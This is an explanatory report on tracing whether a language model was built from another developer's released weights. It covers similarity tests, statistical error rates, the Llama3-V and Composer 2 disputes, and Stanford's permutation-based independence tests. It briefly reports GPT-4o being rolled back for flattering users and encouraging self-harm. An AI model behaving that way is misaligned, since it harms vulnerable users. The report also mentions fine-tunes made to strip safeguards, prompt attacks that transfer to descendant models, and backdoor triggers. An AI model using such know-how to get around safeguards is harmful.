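# Tracing unauthorized descendants of released model weights

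## What counts as a descendant of released weights, and what a test can show

A large language model is a program that continues text. Nearly everything it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve those continuations. The architecture, or design of the network, determines how many weights there are and how they combine. Anyone who has both the weights and the architecture can run the model. A developer may keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them for anyone to download, usually under a licence. Model tracing deals with cases where a company deploys a model under a new name and somebody suspects that the company built it from another developer's released weights. The released model is the source model, and the one under suspicion is the suspect model. The suspect is a descendant if its maker obtained its weights,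 wholly or partly, by modifying the source's.

A developer cannot reliably withdraw a model's weights after publishing them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. People download that model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop anyone using the copies. Taking the files off the site would help only a little, because other people may have stored them or uploaded them elsewhere (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

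Copies are also often published without a record of their parent model. Hugging Face held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Uploaders can name the parent model in an optional field, but nobody verifies the entry. More than 60% of the models there have no documented parentage, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026).

### How a descendant is made

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if its maker trained, quantized or merged another model's weights. Reusing only the architecture or the code does not count. The simplest way to see how much of the original survives is to compute the cosine similarity of the two models' weights, matched position by position. The result is 1 when the weights are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

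Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of examples, for instance to make a model follow instructions. It can alter every weight, but most of the changes are tiny. Bin Adil and Aamir measured a cosine similarity of 0.9998 between the weights of Meta's Llama 2 and those of Nous-Hermes, a model fine-tuned from it. The weights were so close that their tool identified the parent correctly but misclassified Nous-Hermes as a copy in another number format. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer digits so that the model needs less memory. A copy of Mistral-7B rounded to about four bits per weight had a similarity of 0.998 to the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape had a similarity of 0.003.

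Continued pretraining goes much further, training an existing model on a large general body of text, sometimes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). According to *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), the mathematics model Llemma is Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of what Llama 2 itself received. The paper's tests still linked the two models.

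Pruning removes weights, either by setting many to zero or by cutting out whole layers and units. The remaining weights keep their old values until someone trains the model again. Meta's Llama 3.2-3B began as a pruned Llama 3.1-8B, and Zhu and colleagues identified which layer of the larger model each of its layers came from.

Merging blends the weights of two or more models in chosen proportions, so the result has several parents. Most merging methods come close to a weighted sum, so the proportions can sometimes be recovered. The maker of Monarch-7B published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for the model's three parents, and Bin Adil and Aamir recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 from samples of the weights. Their tool still did not certify the model as a merge, because two of the parents were nearly alike.

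Upcycling builds a larger model from the weights of a smaller one. The developer may repeat layers, or copy one block several times to make the separate "experts" of a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of the blocks. The larger model starts with the old weights in new positions. SOLAR-10.7B was expanded from 32 layers to 48 by repeating layers, and the same tool, which compares models layer by layer, found no match for it.

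Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, measured several of these changes side by side. They trained their own small language models, of about 30 million weights each, so they knew every model's history. Their score multiplies the weight matrices within each block of the network, subtracts the part common to all trained networks of this type, and takes the cosine of what is left.

| How the second model was made | Pairs | Mean score | Lowest score |
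|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned through small add-on matrices, then folded into the weights | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Trained for one more pass over the data | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30–70% | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Distilled from the source's outputs | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Trained independently | 21 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

These are light changes to small models. Among full-sized public models, the same score was 0.995 for Llama 2's official chat version but only 0.336 for CodeLlama, which Meta made from Llama 2 by extensive continued pretraining. That is still far above the score of any unrelated model, but the drop shows that enough further training weakens the evidence of descent.

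### Look-alikes

Distillation trains a model on another model's outputs without copying its weights. The student picks up the teacher's style and often much of its ability, but its weights have a separate origin. After distillation, Thakur and Khoury's students chose the same next token as their teachers 1.4 percentage points more often, but their weights still scored like those of unrelated models. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI had accused the Chinese company Moonshot of wide-scale distillation in September 2026. Comparing weights could neither support nor refute that accusation.

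Two developers who train separately on the same web text may also end up with similar models, which reproduce the same facts and make the same mistakes. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their developers separately drew the random numbers that fill a network before training, even if both models were trained on identical data or one was trained on the other's outputs.

A shared architecture is even weaker evidence of descent. Several groups have trained models from scratch with the exact dimensions of Llama 2. Seven of these models, including OpenLLaMA, Baichuan and Yi, scored below 0.001 against Llama 2 in Thakur and Khoury's comparison. The tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads, is a separate component, and a match shows only that both developers use the same one.

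Models with a common ancestor are a difficult case because they share weights even when neither descends from the other. Vicuna and Llama 2's chat version, for example, both come from Llama 2. A test for independence would correctly show that they are related, but the maker of Vicuna would be wrong to read the result as proof of copying. Benchmarks tend to leave out such pairs. Bin Adil and Aamir report no false positives in 107 comparisons, but they excluded pairs such as Zephyr, a fine-tune of the first Mistral-7B, and a later version of Mistral-7B. The exclusion is fair, since those models do share lineage, but it means the figure covers only the risk of falsely accusing the maker of an unrelated model, not of one that shares an ancestor.

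### Related, derived, unauthorized

"They took our model" combines three claims: that the two models are related, that the suspect came from the source, and that the suspect's maker had no right to use the source. Most tests address only the first. Their scores are symmetric, meaning they stay the same when the two models are swapped, so they cannot show which model came first.

Deciding which of two related models is the parent takes further evidence, which a third relative can supply. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) consider a parent and two children that different people fine-tuned separately. The directions in weight space from the parent to the two children are nearly unrelated, since each training run changed the weights in its own way. The directions from one child to its parent and to its sibling overlap, because both involve undoing that child's own training.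 If the two runs moved the weights equally far and at right angles, the cosine between the two directions is 0 at the parent and about 0.71 at the child. So the model with the lower cosine is more likely to be the parent. With one extra model as the third relative, or witness, this rule was right in 95.3% of parent-child decisions, on 176 models from 16 families. The rule assumes that one of the two models is the other's direct parent. Telling such pairs from siblings was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, where guessing would give 50%. These results also depend on what uploaders had declared on Hugging Face, which served as the answer key.

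*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to infer which model descends from which without reading any weights. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to its training examples, and later generations inherit part of that increase. A model that shows the increase for two tasks therefore probably comes after one that shows it for only the first. Given the actual training examples, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% or less for guessing. But the researchers knew every fine-tuning task and had access to every model in the family, which an outsider in a real dispute seldom would. Release dates and training records will often establish the order with less effort.

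Whether the use was unauthorized depends on the licence terms and on what the maker disclosed. A licence may allow any modification and require only credit. Thakur and Khoury warn that their score is not a legal determination and does not by itself prove ownership or wrongdoing. Bin Adil and Aamir word every positive finding as "statistically consistent with derivation".

### What the tester can see, and what there is to find

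A white-box test reads the suspect model's weights or its activations as it runs. A black-box test only sends queries and reads the replies, which is all a tester can do when a company offers its model solely as an online service. Ogawa and colleagues use what they call grey-box access, where the service also returns the probability of each token. A descendant inherits weights, but a model's replies reflect everything that shaped its behaviour, including distillation and shared data, so a black-box tester has more innocent explanations to rule out.

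There are three kinds of evidence. A fingerprint is a feature a model already has that helps identify it and its descendants, such as a pattern in its weights or answers. A planted fingerprint is a secret response to chosen queries that the developer trains into the model before release. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output that the holder of a key can detect. These terms are not used consistently in the field. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same mechanism, a trained reply to a secret trigger, under the names "instructional fingerprinting" and "backdoor watermarking", and it classes every deliberately embedded mark as a watermark. In a dispute, the name matters less than whether the mark was added before release, because a developer who released a model without one can only look for features the model already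 had, and must then show that unrelated models lack them.

### Reading a result

That last step is statistical. The null hypothesis, which the tester tries to rule out, is that the suspect and source are unrelated. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. A tester can estimate it with control models, which are known to be unrelated to the source.

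Suppose a suspect scores 0.62 for similarity to the source, and 19 unrelated control models score between 0.05 and 0.40. If the suspect were just another unrelated model, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest of the 20, so the p-value is 0.05. A tester who calls every model that beats all 19 controls a descendant will wrongly accuse 5% of unrelated models on average, which is the test's false positive rate. If the same rule identifies 45 of 50 true descendants, its power is 90%. The probability that the suspect is a descendant also depends on the base rate, meaning how common descendants are among the models tested, so a p-value of 0.05 does not make that probability 95%.

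The number of controls limits how strong such a result can be. With *n* controls, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(*n* + 1). Thakur and Khoury compared Llama 2 with seven control models, so their p-value cannot be lower than 1/8, however far CodeLlama's 0.336 is above the controls. The controls must also be independent of one another, and ten fine-tunes of a single unrelated model count as roughly one control. Independence also matters when a tool has made no false positives. A tool with a true false positive rate of nearly 3% would have about a 1 in 20 chance of making none in 107 independent comparisons. Bin Adil and Aamir's 107 comparisons were not independent, because the same models recur in them.

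A test can produce very few false positives and still miss some true descendants. When Li and colleagues ran a black-box test by Nikolic and colleagues on 160 true descendants and 2,400 mismatched pairs, it identified 146 of the descendants, a power of about 91%. Their reported precision of 99.32% implies one false match. A negative result from that test would therefore be much weaker evidence than a positive one.

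Which error matters more depends on who is using the test. Developers want to enforce licences, which Ogawa and colleagues note can mean tracing a model's descendants beyond its direct children. Governments that pay for a domestic model want to know whether the developer trained it from scratch, the claim at issue over South Korea's Solar Open. In both cases a positive result is an accusation, or close to one, and Bin Adil and Aamir set their thresholds on the view that a false accusation is the worst mistake a tracing tool can make. But for a company that wants proof that a contractor fine-tuned the model it specified, a positive result clears the contractor, and a false positive would hide a substitution.

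A safety auditor who finds a dangerous flaw in a released model wants a list of everything built on it. Missing a descendant is worse than listing a few unrelated models, because the missed descendant stays in service with the flaw, while the unrelated models only lead to some wasted inspections. Hostile prompts tuned against a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts tuned on unrelated models, according to research that Ogawa and colleagues cite, and one method for detecting backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) needs the base model's weights to work well. Casper and colleagues add that there are thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

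## Llama3-V and Composer 2: two descents that were admitted

Evidence of descent is easiest to judge once the truth is known. In two public disputes, over Llama3-V in 2024 and Composer 2 in 2026, people behind the suspect model admitted within days that it was built on another model. By then their accusers had pointed to several kinds of evidence, some much better than others: matching code, matching tokenizers, shared mistakes, suspiciously close weights and a leaked model name.

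### The case against Llama3-V

In May 2024 ModelBest, a Beijing company with roots in a Tsinghua University laboratory, released MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model that answers questions about images. On May 29 Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, undergraduates at Stanford, and Mustafa Aljadery, a graduate of the University of Southern California, announced a similar model, Llama3-V. They said it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4V and cost less than $500 to train.

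On June 2 a GitHub user pointed out that Llama3-V had the same structure and configuration file as ModelBest's MiniCPM model, according to Caixin Global's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024). Aljadery replied that Llama3-V predated MiniCPM's public release and had borrowed only a tokenizer, as Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model* recounts. The team then hid the model on Hugging Face, citing technical problems, Yicai reported. Sharma and Garg apologized on X on June 3.

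Sharma and Garg admitted less than the headlines suggested. Sharma said that Aljadery had written the code, that he and Garg had helped to promote the model, and that Aljadery had not answered their request for the training code. Zhu and Zhao (2024), in *Stanford students apologize for copying Chinese-developed open source AI model*, add that Aljadery's website had disappeared and his X account was private. The apology supports the technical evidence but does not replace it, because Sharma and Garg conceded only that the work was not original. They could not explain where the weights came from, and Aljadery, the one person who could have, stayed silent.

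The fullest technical account is *Did Stanford's Llama3‑V Steal MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5?*, in which the programming blogger Java Tech Enthusiast condensed other people's findings. The files defining the two models matched line by line except for variable names. Llama3-V's weights ran in MiniCPM's code without changes, and MiniCPM's weights ran in Llama3-V's code once the variables were renamed.

That shows copied code and an identical architecture, but anyone can download a model's code and train new weights with it. In November 2023, programmers had similarly accused a company founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee of copying the architecture of Meta's Llama. The company's model, Yi, is one of the seven that Thakur and Khoury later found to have weights unrelated to Llama 2's.

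Aljadery said that he had taken Llama3-V's tokenizer from an earlier MiniCPM project, but the files released with that project had a different size and different contents. The tokenizer matched the one in MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, and TechNode reported that it included special symbols that ModelBest had created for that model. Whoever assembled Llama3-V must therefore have had files from the model that it supposedly predated. This undermines Aljadery's defence but does not prove that the weights were copied, because he could have taken the tokenizer and trained the weights himself.

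### Shared mistakes on unpublished data

Llama3-V could also read characters from the Warring States period (475–221 BC) written in ink on bamboo slips, an unusual skill that ModelBest had taught its own model. The slips belong to Tsinghua University, which received them as a donation in 2008. Li Dahai, ModelBest's chief executive, said that his team had spent months scanning the characters one by one and labelling them.

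According to a leaked screenshot described in Global Times' *Stanford AI project team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese model* (2024), Li wrote on WeChat that the two models gave very similar answers, including the same errors, and that some of the data behind them was unreleased. In TMTPost's *Stanford AI Team Apologizes For Plagiarizing Chinese University's Model*, ModelBest's chief scientist, Liu Zhiyuan, made the same two points and said that the team had never made its labelled scans public.

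Java Tech Enthusiast gives figures for a test on 1,000 images of slip characters. The two models gave identical answers on 87% of the images, far more than any other pair of models in the test. Llama3-V made 236 errors and MiniCPM made 194, with 182 images defeating both. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | MiniCPM right | MiniCPM wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-V right | 752 | 12 | 764 |
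| Llama3-V wrong | 54 | 182 | 236 |
| Total | 806 | 194 | 1,000 |

If the two models had made their errors independently, both would have misread only about 46 of the same images. That comparison is a little unfair, because some characters are harder to read and unrelated models would misread them too. Counting how often the two models gave the same wrong answer is more revealing. They agreed on about 870 images and were both right on 752 of those, so they must have chosen the same wrong character on roughly 118.

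Those 118 images are stronger evidence than the 752. When MiniCPM was right, Llama3-V was right 93% of the time. But an unrelated model with the same overall accuracy would be right on at least 76% of those images, and probably more, since they were the easier ones. A shared correct answer is therefore at most 1.2 times as likely from a copy as from an unrelated model.

When MiniCPM was wrong, Llama3-V made the identical mistake 61% of the time. If an unrelated model had also misread every one of those images, picking at random each time from ten plausible wrong characters, it would have matched MiniCPM's mistake only 10% of the time. Each shared mistake would then be about six times as likely if Llama3-V is a copy. The figure of ten is invented, but the reasoning holds for any sensible number. Accurate models tend to agree on right answers even when they are unrelated, but they are less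 likely to make the same mistake because there are many possible wrong answers.

The data was also private. Two developers training on the same public dataset might learn the same mistakes from its faulty labels, but ModelBest had never released its labels, so that explanation would require a leak. The private data also shows the direction of copying, which a similarity score cannot show. ModelBest made the scans, so the skill must have passed from MiniCPM to Llama3-V.

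One explanation that doesn't involve copied weights remains possible. MiniCPM was publicly available, so a developer with pictures of the slips could have collected its answers and trained a separate model on them. This distilled model would make many of the same mistakes without containing any of MiniCPM's weights. The test also needed better controls. The other models probably could not read the slips at all, in which case their low agreement shows only that the skill was rare. A proper control would have been a model trained independently to read the slips, but nobody outside ModelBest had the labelled scans to train one.

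### Differences between the weights

Both teams had published their weights, so outsiders could look for copying directly. On June 4 the programmer TomoshibiAkira (2024) posted a script for this, *Compare MiniCPM and LLaMa3V weights*. It subtracts blocks of weights that have the same name in both models, then prints the average and spread of the differences beside the average size of the weights. The script stops if the two lists of names differ, but according to a comment in the code, they are the same. TomoshibiAkira posted the code without its output.

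According to IT Services Circle, an online IT publication that summarized the allegations, the differences between Llama3-V's weights and MiniCPM's followed a bell curve centred near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0014. The post suggests that somebody had simply added a little random noise to MiniCPM's weights.

The reported weight difference of 0.0014 could be the strongest evidence in the case, because distillation cannot produce closely matching weights. Two unrelated sets of weights differ by about as much as the weights themselves vary, or slightly more, so 0.0014 means little without the typical size of the weights. The script prints that size, but IT Services Circle omits it.

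A second difficulty is that the two models shared an ancestor. ModelBest had built its model, MiniCPM, from Meta's Llama3-8B-Instruct and an image encoder, SigLip-400M, and Llama3-V also came from Llama 3. Their language components would therefore have had similar weights even without copying, like those of Vicuna and Llama 2's chat version. To rule out shared ancestry as the explanation, a tester would check whether Llama3-V was closer to MiniCPM than to Llama 3. The tester would also look at the parts ModelBest had trained itself, such as the resampler, which condenses the image encoder's output for the language model.

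It also helps to compare the differences across layers, because ordinary training changes some layers more than others. Differences with the same spread in every block would look much more like added noise than like two separate training runs. TomoshibiAkira's script would show the spread in each block, which can't be seen in a single overall figure.

Java Tech Enthusiast reports that someone also tested the explanation by adding slight noise to MiniCPM's weights, and got a model that behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because a little noise hardly changes how a model behaves. The altered copy still behaved like MiniCPM, and Llama3-V was already known to do the same.

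The combined evidence is convincing. Identical code, an ability to read unpublished material, identical mistakes and nearly identical weights are very unlikely to have all arisen by coincidence, and Aljadery never produced the training code that could have explained them. But nobody calculated a false positive rate, or published comparisons with enough unrelated models for anyone else to calculate it.

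### Composer 2 and the leaked identifier

There was less evidence in the Composer 2 dispute than in the Llama3-V one, but the admission was much fuller. Cursor sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent that writes and runs code. On March 19, 2026, it launched Composer 2, a model for that agent. In the launch post, Cursor credited the model's improvement to its first continued pretraining run but did not name the model it had started from, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Attentive readers could therefore tell that Composer 2 had a parent model, but not which one.

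A developer called Fynn answered it on X by posting the identifier "accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", which had turned up in use for the model. Anysphere is Cursor's parent company, and Kimi K2.5 is a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had released. VibecodeHQ's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* says that "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces its successful attempts, and that "0317" is probably a date, March 17.

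Someone chose the identifier, presumably to keep track of what the model was, so it gave the exact version of the parent, the type of training and the direction of descent. No similarity score gives that much. But engineers reuse old names and leave placeholders in place, and an outsider could not check that the weights matched the label. Because a label is a written record rather than a measurement, there is also no way to put an error rate on it.

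Moonshot's head of pretraining, Yulun Du, then wrote that his team had tested Composer 2's tokenizer and found it "identical to our Kimi tokenizer". He concluded that the model was "almost certainly" a further fine-tune of Moonshot's. The tokenizer alone would not justify that confidence, since Cursor could have used it with its own weights, as Aljadery said he had done.

Cursor's launch post made the tokenizer match stronger evidence, because it said that Cursor had continued the training of an existing model. A developer who does this will normally keep the model's tokenizer, since a language model learns a separate set of numbers for every token its tokenizer can produce. The Kimi tokenizer therefore pointed strongly to a Kimi model, but it could not show which one if Moonshot used the same tokenizer in several.

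Cursor soon confirmed the descent. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to mention Kimi "a miss", and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base. Cursor chose it after comparing candidate models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming, and how well they kept track of changing information. It then trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large collection of data, mostly code, and finished with reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, which updated all the weights. Cursor also created a few layers from scratch to speed up the model's replies. Those layers don't descend from Kimi, so a tester who compared only them would find no link.

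Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model, Kimi K2.5, and the rest into Cursor's own training. The figure helps in judging how much credit Cursor deserves, but it does not measure how much of Kimi survives in the weights. In reinforcement learning, a model has to attempt each task before its weights can be adjusted, and a long programming task can involve hundreds of steps, so much of the computing goes into producing the attempts. Composer 2 is a descendant of Kimi K2.5 whether its weights stayed close to Kimi's or moved far from them.

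### Descent with permission

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under the permissive MIT licence with one added clause, which a user quoted in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*. Any commercial product or service that uses the model or a derivative of it must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in its user interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* calculates that Cursor's reported revenue of more than $2 billion a year comes to about $167 million a month, which is more than eight times the revenue threshold.

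From those facts, many people concluded that Cursor had broken the licence. Several Moonshot employees seemed to agree, and posted that Cursor had never asked them for permission. They then deleted the posts, as DeepakNess' *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5* noted at the time. Moonshot's official Kimi account later said that Cursor had used the model through Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company, as part of an authorized commercial partnership.

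A separate agreement of that kind can replace the terms of a public licence. The companies' statements do not make clear whether this one also freed Cursor from having to display the name. When Cursor launched Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it credited Kimi K2.5 at the start of its announcement, but Digital Applied (2026) could not confirm that the name appeared in the product.

So the accusers were right about the descent, but Moonshot said that no one had infringed its rights. Even a flawless test of the weights could not have settled whether there was infringement, because that depended on a contract. Moonshot's own employees apparently got this wrong despite having good evidence of where the model came from.

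In the Llama3-V case, too, the developers could have reused the model legitimately. Plagiarism Today describes MiniCPM as released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which would have allowed the use with proper attribution. In Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024), Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called such borrowing normal in the field as long as developers credit their sources. Neither team gave that credit. The Llama3-V team also presented another group's work as a new invention, whereas Cursor had done extensive training of its own.

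### If Cursor had renamed the model

If the identifier had been a meaningless code, the public evidence would have been a tokenizer that matched Moonshot's and a launch post that mentioned continued pretraining. That would have been good reason to suspect that Composer 2 came from some Kimi model, but probably not enough to name the version, and Cursor could have declined to comment.

Cursor sells access to Composer 2 but does not release its weights, so an outsider could only have run a black-box test, comparing its replies with those of Kimi K2.5 and of unrelated control models. Cursor's training would have made that test harder because it rewarded a particular style of coding and communication, and the product also adds its own instructions and tools to each request. Two models could therefore give similar replies because both had been through Cursor's process, or different replies even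 though one was derived from the other.

Moonshot might have done better by borrowing ModelBest's approach: teaching Kimi K2.5 something obscure from unpublished data, then checking whether Composer 2 made the same mistakes with it. The approach depends on luck, because the developer must have some private material, the model must have learned it imperfectly, and later training must not have erased the errors. Llama3-V was a favourable case because its weights had apparently hardly changed. Composer 2 had undergone long further training on code, and nobody has published a test of which of Kimi's peculiar mistakes survived.

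Business records would have been more reliable evidence of Composer 2's origin. Fireworks AI knew which model it was hosting, and an auditor or a court could have asked for its files or Cursor's training logs. No such records appeared in the Llama3-V case, but the weights had been public for a few days. Anyone who had downloaded them could still run TomoshibiAkira's comparison script after the team hid Llama3-V, because the script reads both models from local folders.

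These two disputes are a poor guide to how often such evidence turns up. They became famous because someone had left a giveaway in public view, and a developer who left none would not appear among the admitted cases. Nobody in either dispute could say how often the same evidence would have pointed to an unrelated model, which matters more when the accused developer denies everything.

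## The Stanford independence tests: exact error rates from two sets of weights

The people who compared Llama3-V with MiniCPM could measure how close the two sets of weights were, but not how often unrelated models come that close. At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, Zhu and colleagues at Stanford University presented a way to calculate that frequency. The test requires the weights of both models but no training data or separate control models, because its controls are rearranged copies of one of the two models.

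The null hypothesis is that the two models began from independent random initializations, meaning the weights each network has before training. Zhu and colleagues treat only these starting weights as random, and everything else, including the training data, its order and the settings of the run, as a fixed procedure that turns them into finished weights. Shared training data, the most common innocent explanation for similar models, therefore cannot raise the test's false positive rate.

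### Shuffled copies as controls

Every block of a language model has a feed-forward layer, which passes its input through thousands of hidden units and combines their outputs. Each unit has incoming weights, which determine what it responds to, and outgoing weights, which determine what it adds to the result. The order of the units is arbitrary, so swapping any two of them, along with all their weights, would not change the model's answers.

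The order is arbitrary during training too. Every unit's starting weights come from the same distribution, so a starting network is exactly as likely as any reshuffled version of it. The standard training algorithms then adjust each unit without regard to its position, so reshuffling the starting network would produce the same trained model with its units reshuffled in the same way. Zhu and colleagues write this as π(A(θ)) = A(π(θ)), where θ is the starting weights, A is the training procedure and π is a reshuffling.

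Training was therefore as likely to produce a shuffled copy of the finished model as the model itself, and a tester can make such copies without training anything. The simplest form of the test uses them as controls. The tester picks a measure of similarity, such as the distance between two models' weights, and calculates it between the suspect and the source, then between the suspect and each of many shuffled copies of the source. The p-value is the share of source versions, including the original, that are at least as similar to the suspect as the original is.

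If the models are unrelated, the original is no more likely than any shuffled copy to match the suspect best. If the suspect descends from the source, it has inherited the source's order along with its weights, so only the original lines up with it. With 99 shuffled copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 100.

These copies are not independent of one another, because they all contain the same units. Ordinary control models must be independent, but this argument requires only that every version was equally likely.

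The choice of similarity measure doesn't affect the false positive rate either. A poor measure will miss descendants, but it is applied the same way to the original and the shuffled copies. Zhu and colleagues could therefore use the distance between weights, which Xu and colleagues had called unreliable in 2024 because some related models lie farther apart than some unrelated ones. The raw distances do overlap in that way, but ranking each one against the distances for shuffled versions of the same pair removed the problem.

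### Matching the units

Shuffling takes a lot of computation when a tester wants very strong evidence, because a p-value of one in a million requires about a million shuffled copies of a model with billions of weights. The team's main tests avoid this by using a statistic whose distribution under the null hypothesis is known in advance.

The tester takes the same weight matrix, with one row for each hidden unit, from the same block of both models and computes the cosine similarity between every unit of the source and every unit of the suspect. An algorithm then pairs the units one to one to maximize the total similarity. In a fine-tuned descendant, each unit usually still resembles the source unit with the same number more than any other. If the models are unrelated, every pairing is equally likely, because shuffling the source's units shuffles the pairing in the same way, and every shuffle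 was equally likely.

Suppose the layer had only four hidden units. The pairing then lists which of the suspect's units is paired with each of the source's units 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible lists, and only 1-2-3-4 is a perfect match. An unrelated model would produce that list by chance one time in 24, so the p-value is about 0.04.

Real pairings may be close to the original order without matching it exactly, so the test scores them with Spearman's rank correlation:

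r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here *h* is the number of units and *d* is how far each unit has moved from its original place. The list 1-2-3-4 scores 1 and its reverse scores −1. In the list 2-1-3-4, two neighbours have swapped places, so Σd² is 2 and r is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Three of the 24 possible lists have one such swap. Counting the unchanged list, an unrelated model would score 0.8 or higher 4 times in 24, which is too often for that score to be evidence that two models are related.

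Four units are far too few, but each block of Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336. The number of ways to order them has more than 53,000 digits, far too many to list, so the tester converts the correlation into a p-value with a standard formula based on the t-distribution. With that many units, a correlation of only 0.1 would have a p-value below 10⁻³². The test can therefore still work when many of the suspect's units have changed so much that the algorithm pairs them wrongly, as long as enough of the others still resemble their own ancestors more than they resemble thousands of alternatives.

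The last step combines the blocks' p-values using Fisher's method. For unrelated models, these p-values are independent because shuffling the units in one block doesn't affect the order in any other. The method adds up their natural logarithms, multiplies the sum by −2 and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom for each block. Many weak results can together give strong evidence. If each of the 32 blocks in a 7-billion-weight Llama model had a p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about 1 in 60 million.

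Zhu and colleagues run the matching in two ways. One compares the units' incoming weights. The other gives both models the same random token sequences and compares how strongly each unit responds.

### What the guarantee depends on

These p-values are exact, meaning that an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring below 0.001. Zhu and colleagues note that the tester can therefore set the false positive rate directly by choosing a threshold. This matters most when the tester screens many models. If all 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face held models that were compatible with the test and unrelated to the source, a threshold of 0.001 would produce about 2,900 false matches. A threshold of 10⁻¹² would almost certainly produce none.

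The guarantee requires the initialization and the training procedure to treat all hidden units in a layer alike. Standard methods of choosing the random starting weights and common training algorithms such as Adam do this. Giving each unit a different learning rate based on its position would break the assumption, but Zhu and colleagues call that example contrived. The simplest form of the proof doesn't cover dropout, which switches off random units during training, so they extend the proof to include it.

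Only one of the two models has to meet these conditions. A developer who knows how its own model was made can therefore trust a positive result without relying on the suspect's maker. This helps because an accuser usually has full records for its own model and none for the other. The theory behind other p-values can be weaker. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025), for instance, assumes that the alignment between unrelated models is uniformly random, whereas the Stanford team derives the random order from how training works.

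The guarantee covers false accusations but not missed descendants. The matching requires layers of the same size, and someone could defeat it by deliberately altering a copy, so a high p-value does not rule out that a model is a descendant. A low p-value shows only that the models are related, not that one descends from the other.

An extremely small p-value also overstates how sure anyone can be. When the calculation gives 10⁻³⁰⁰, a mistaken accusation is more likely to come from a mislabelled file or a bug in the code than from chance.

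### Results on models of known origin

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models that have documented origins and share the architecture of the 7-billion-weight Llama. The models belong to six separately trained families and form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related and 141 are not. Every related pair got a p-value of 0.01 on the shuffling test, the lowest that test could give. On both matching tests, the related pairs' p-values were below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the software to represent. The p-values of the unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

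These are some of the comparisons with Llama 2. Output divergence measures how differently two models predict the next token. It is on a logarithmic scale, and a more negative number means more similar predictions.

| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Descendant? | Output divergence (log) | P-value, shuffling | P-value, matched weights | P-value, matched responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaMA | No | −11.10 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
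| Vicuna 1.1 | No | −10.40 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | −8.38 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | 0.01 | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| CodeLlama | Yes | −10.62 | 0.01 | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | Yes | −10.24 | 0.01 | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Orca 2 | Yes | −10.34 | 0.01 | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Vicuna 1.1 came from the original LLaMA and Vicuna 1.5 from Llama 2, and the tests correctly distinguished the two.

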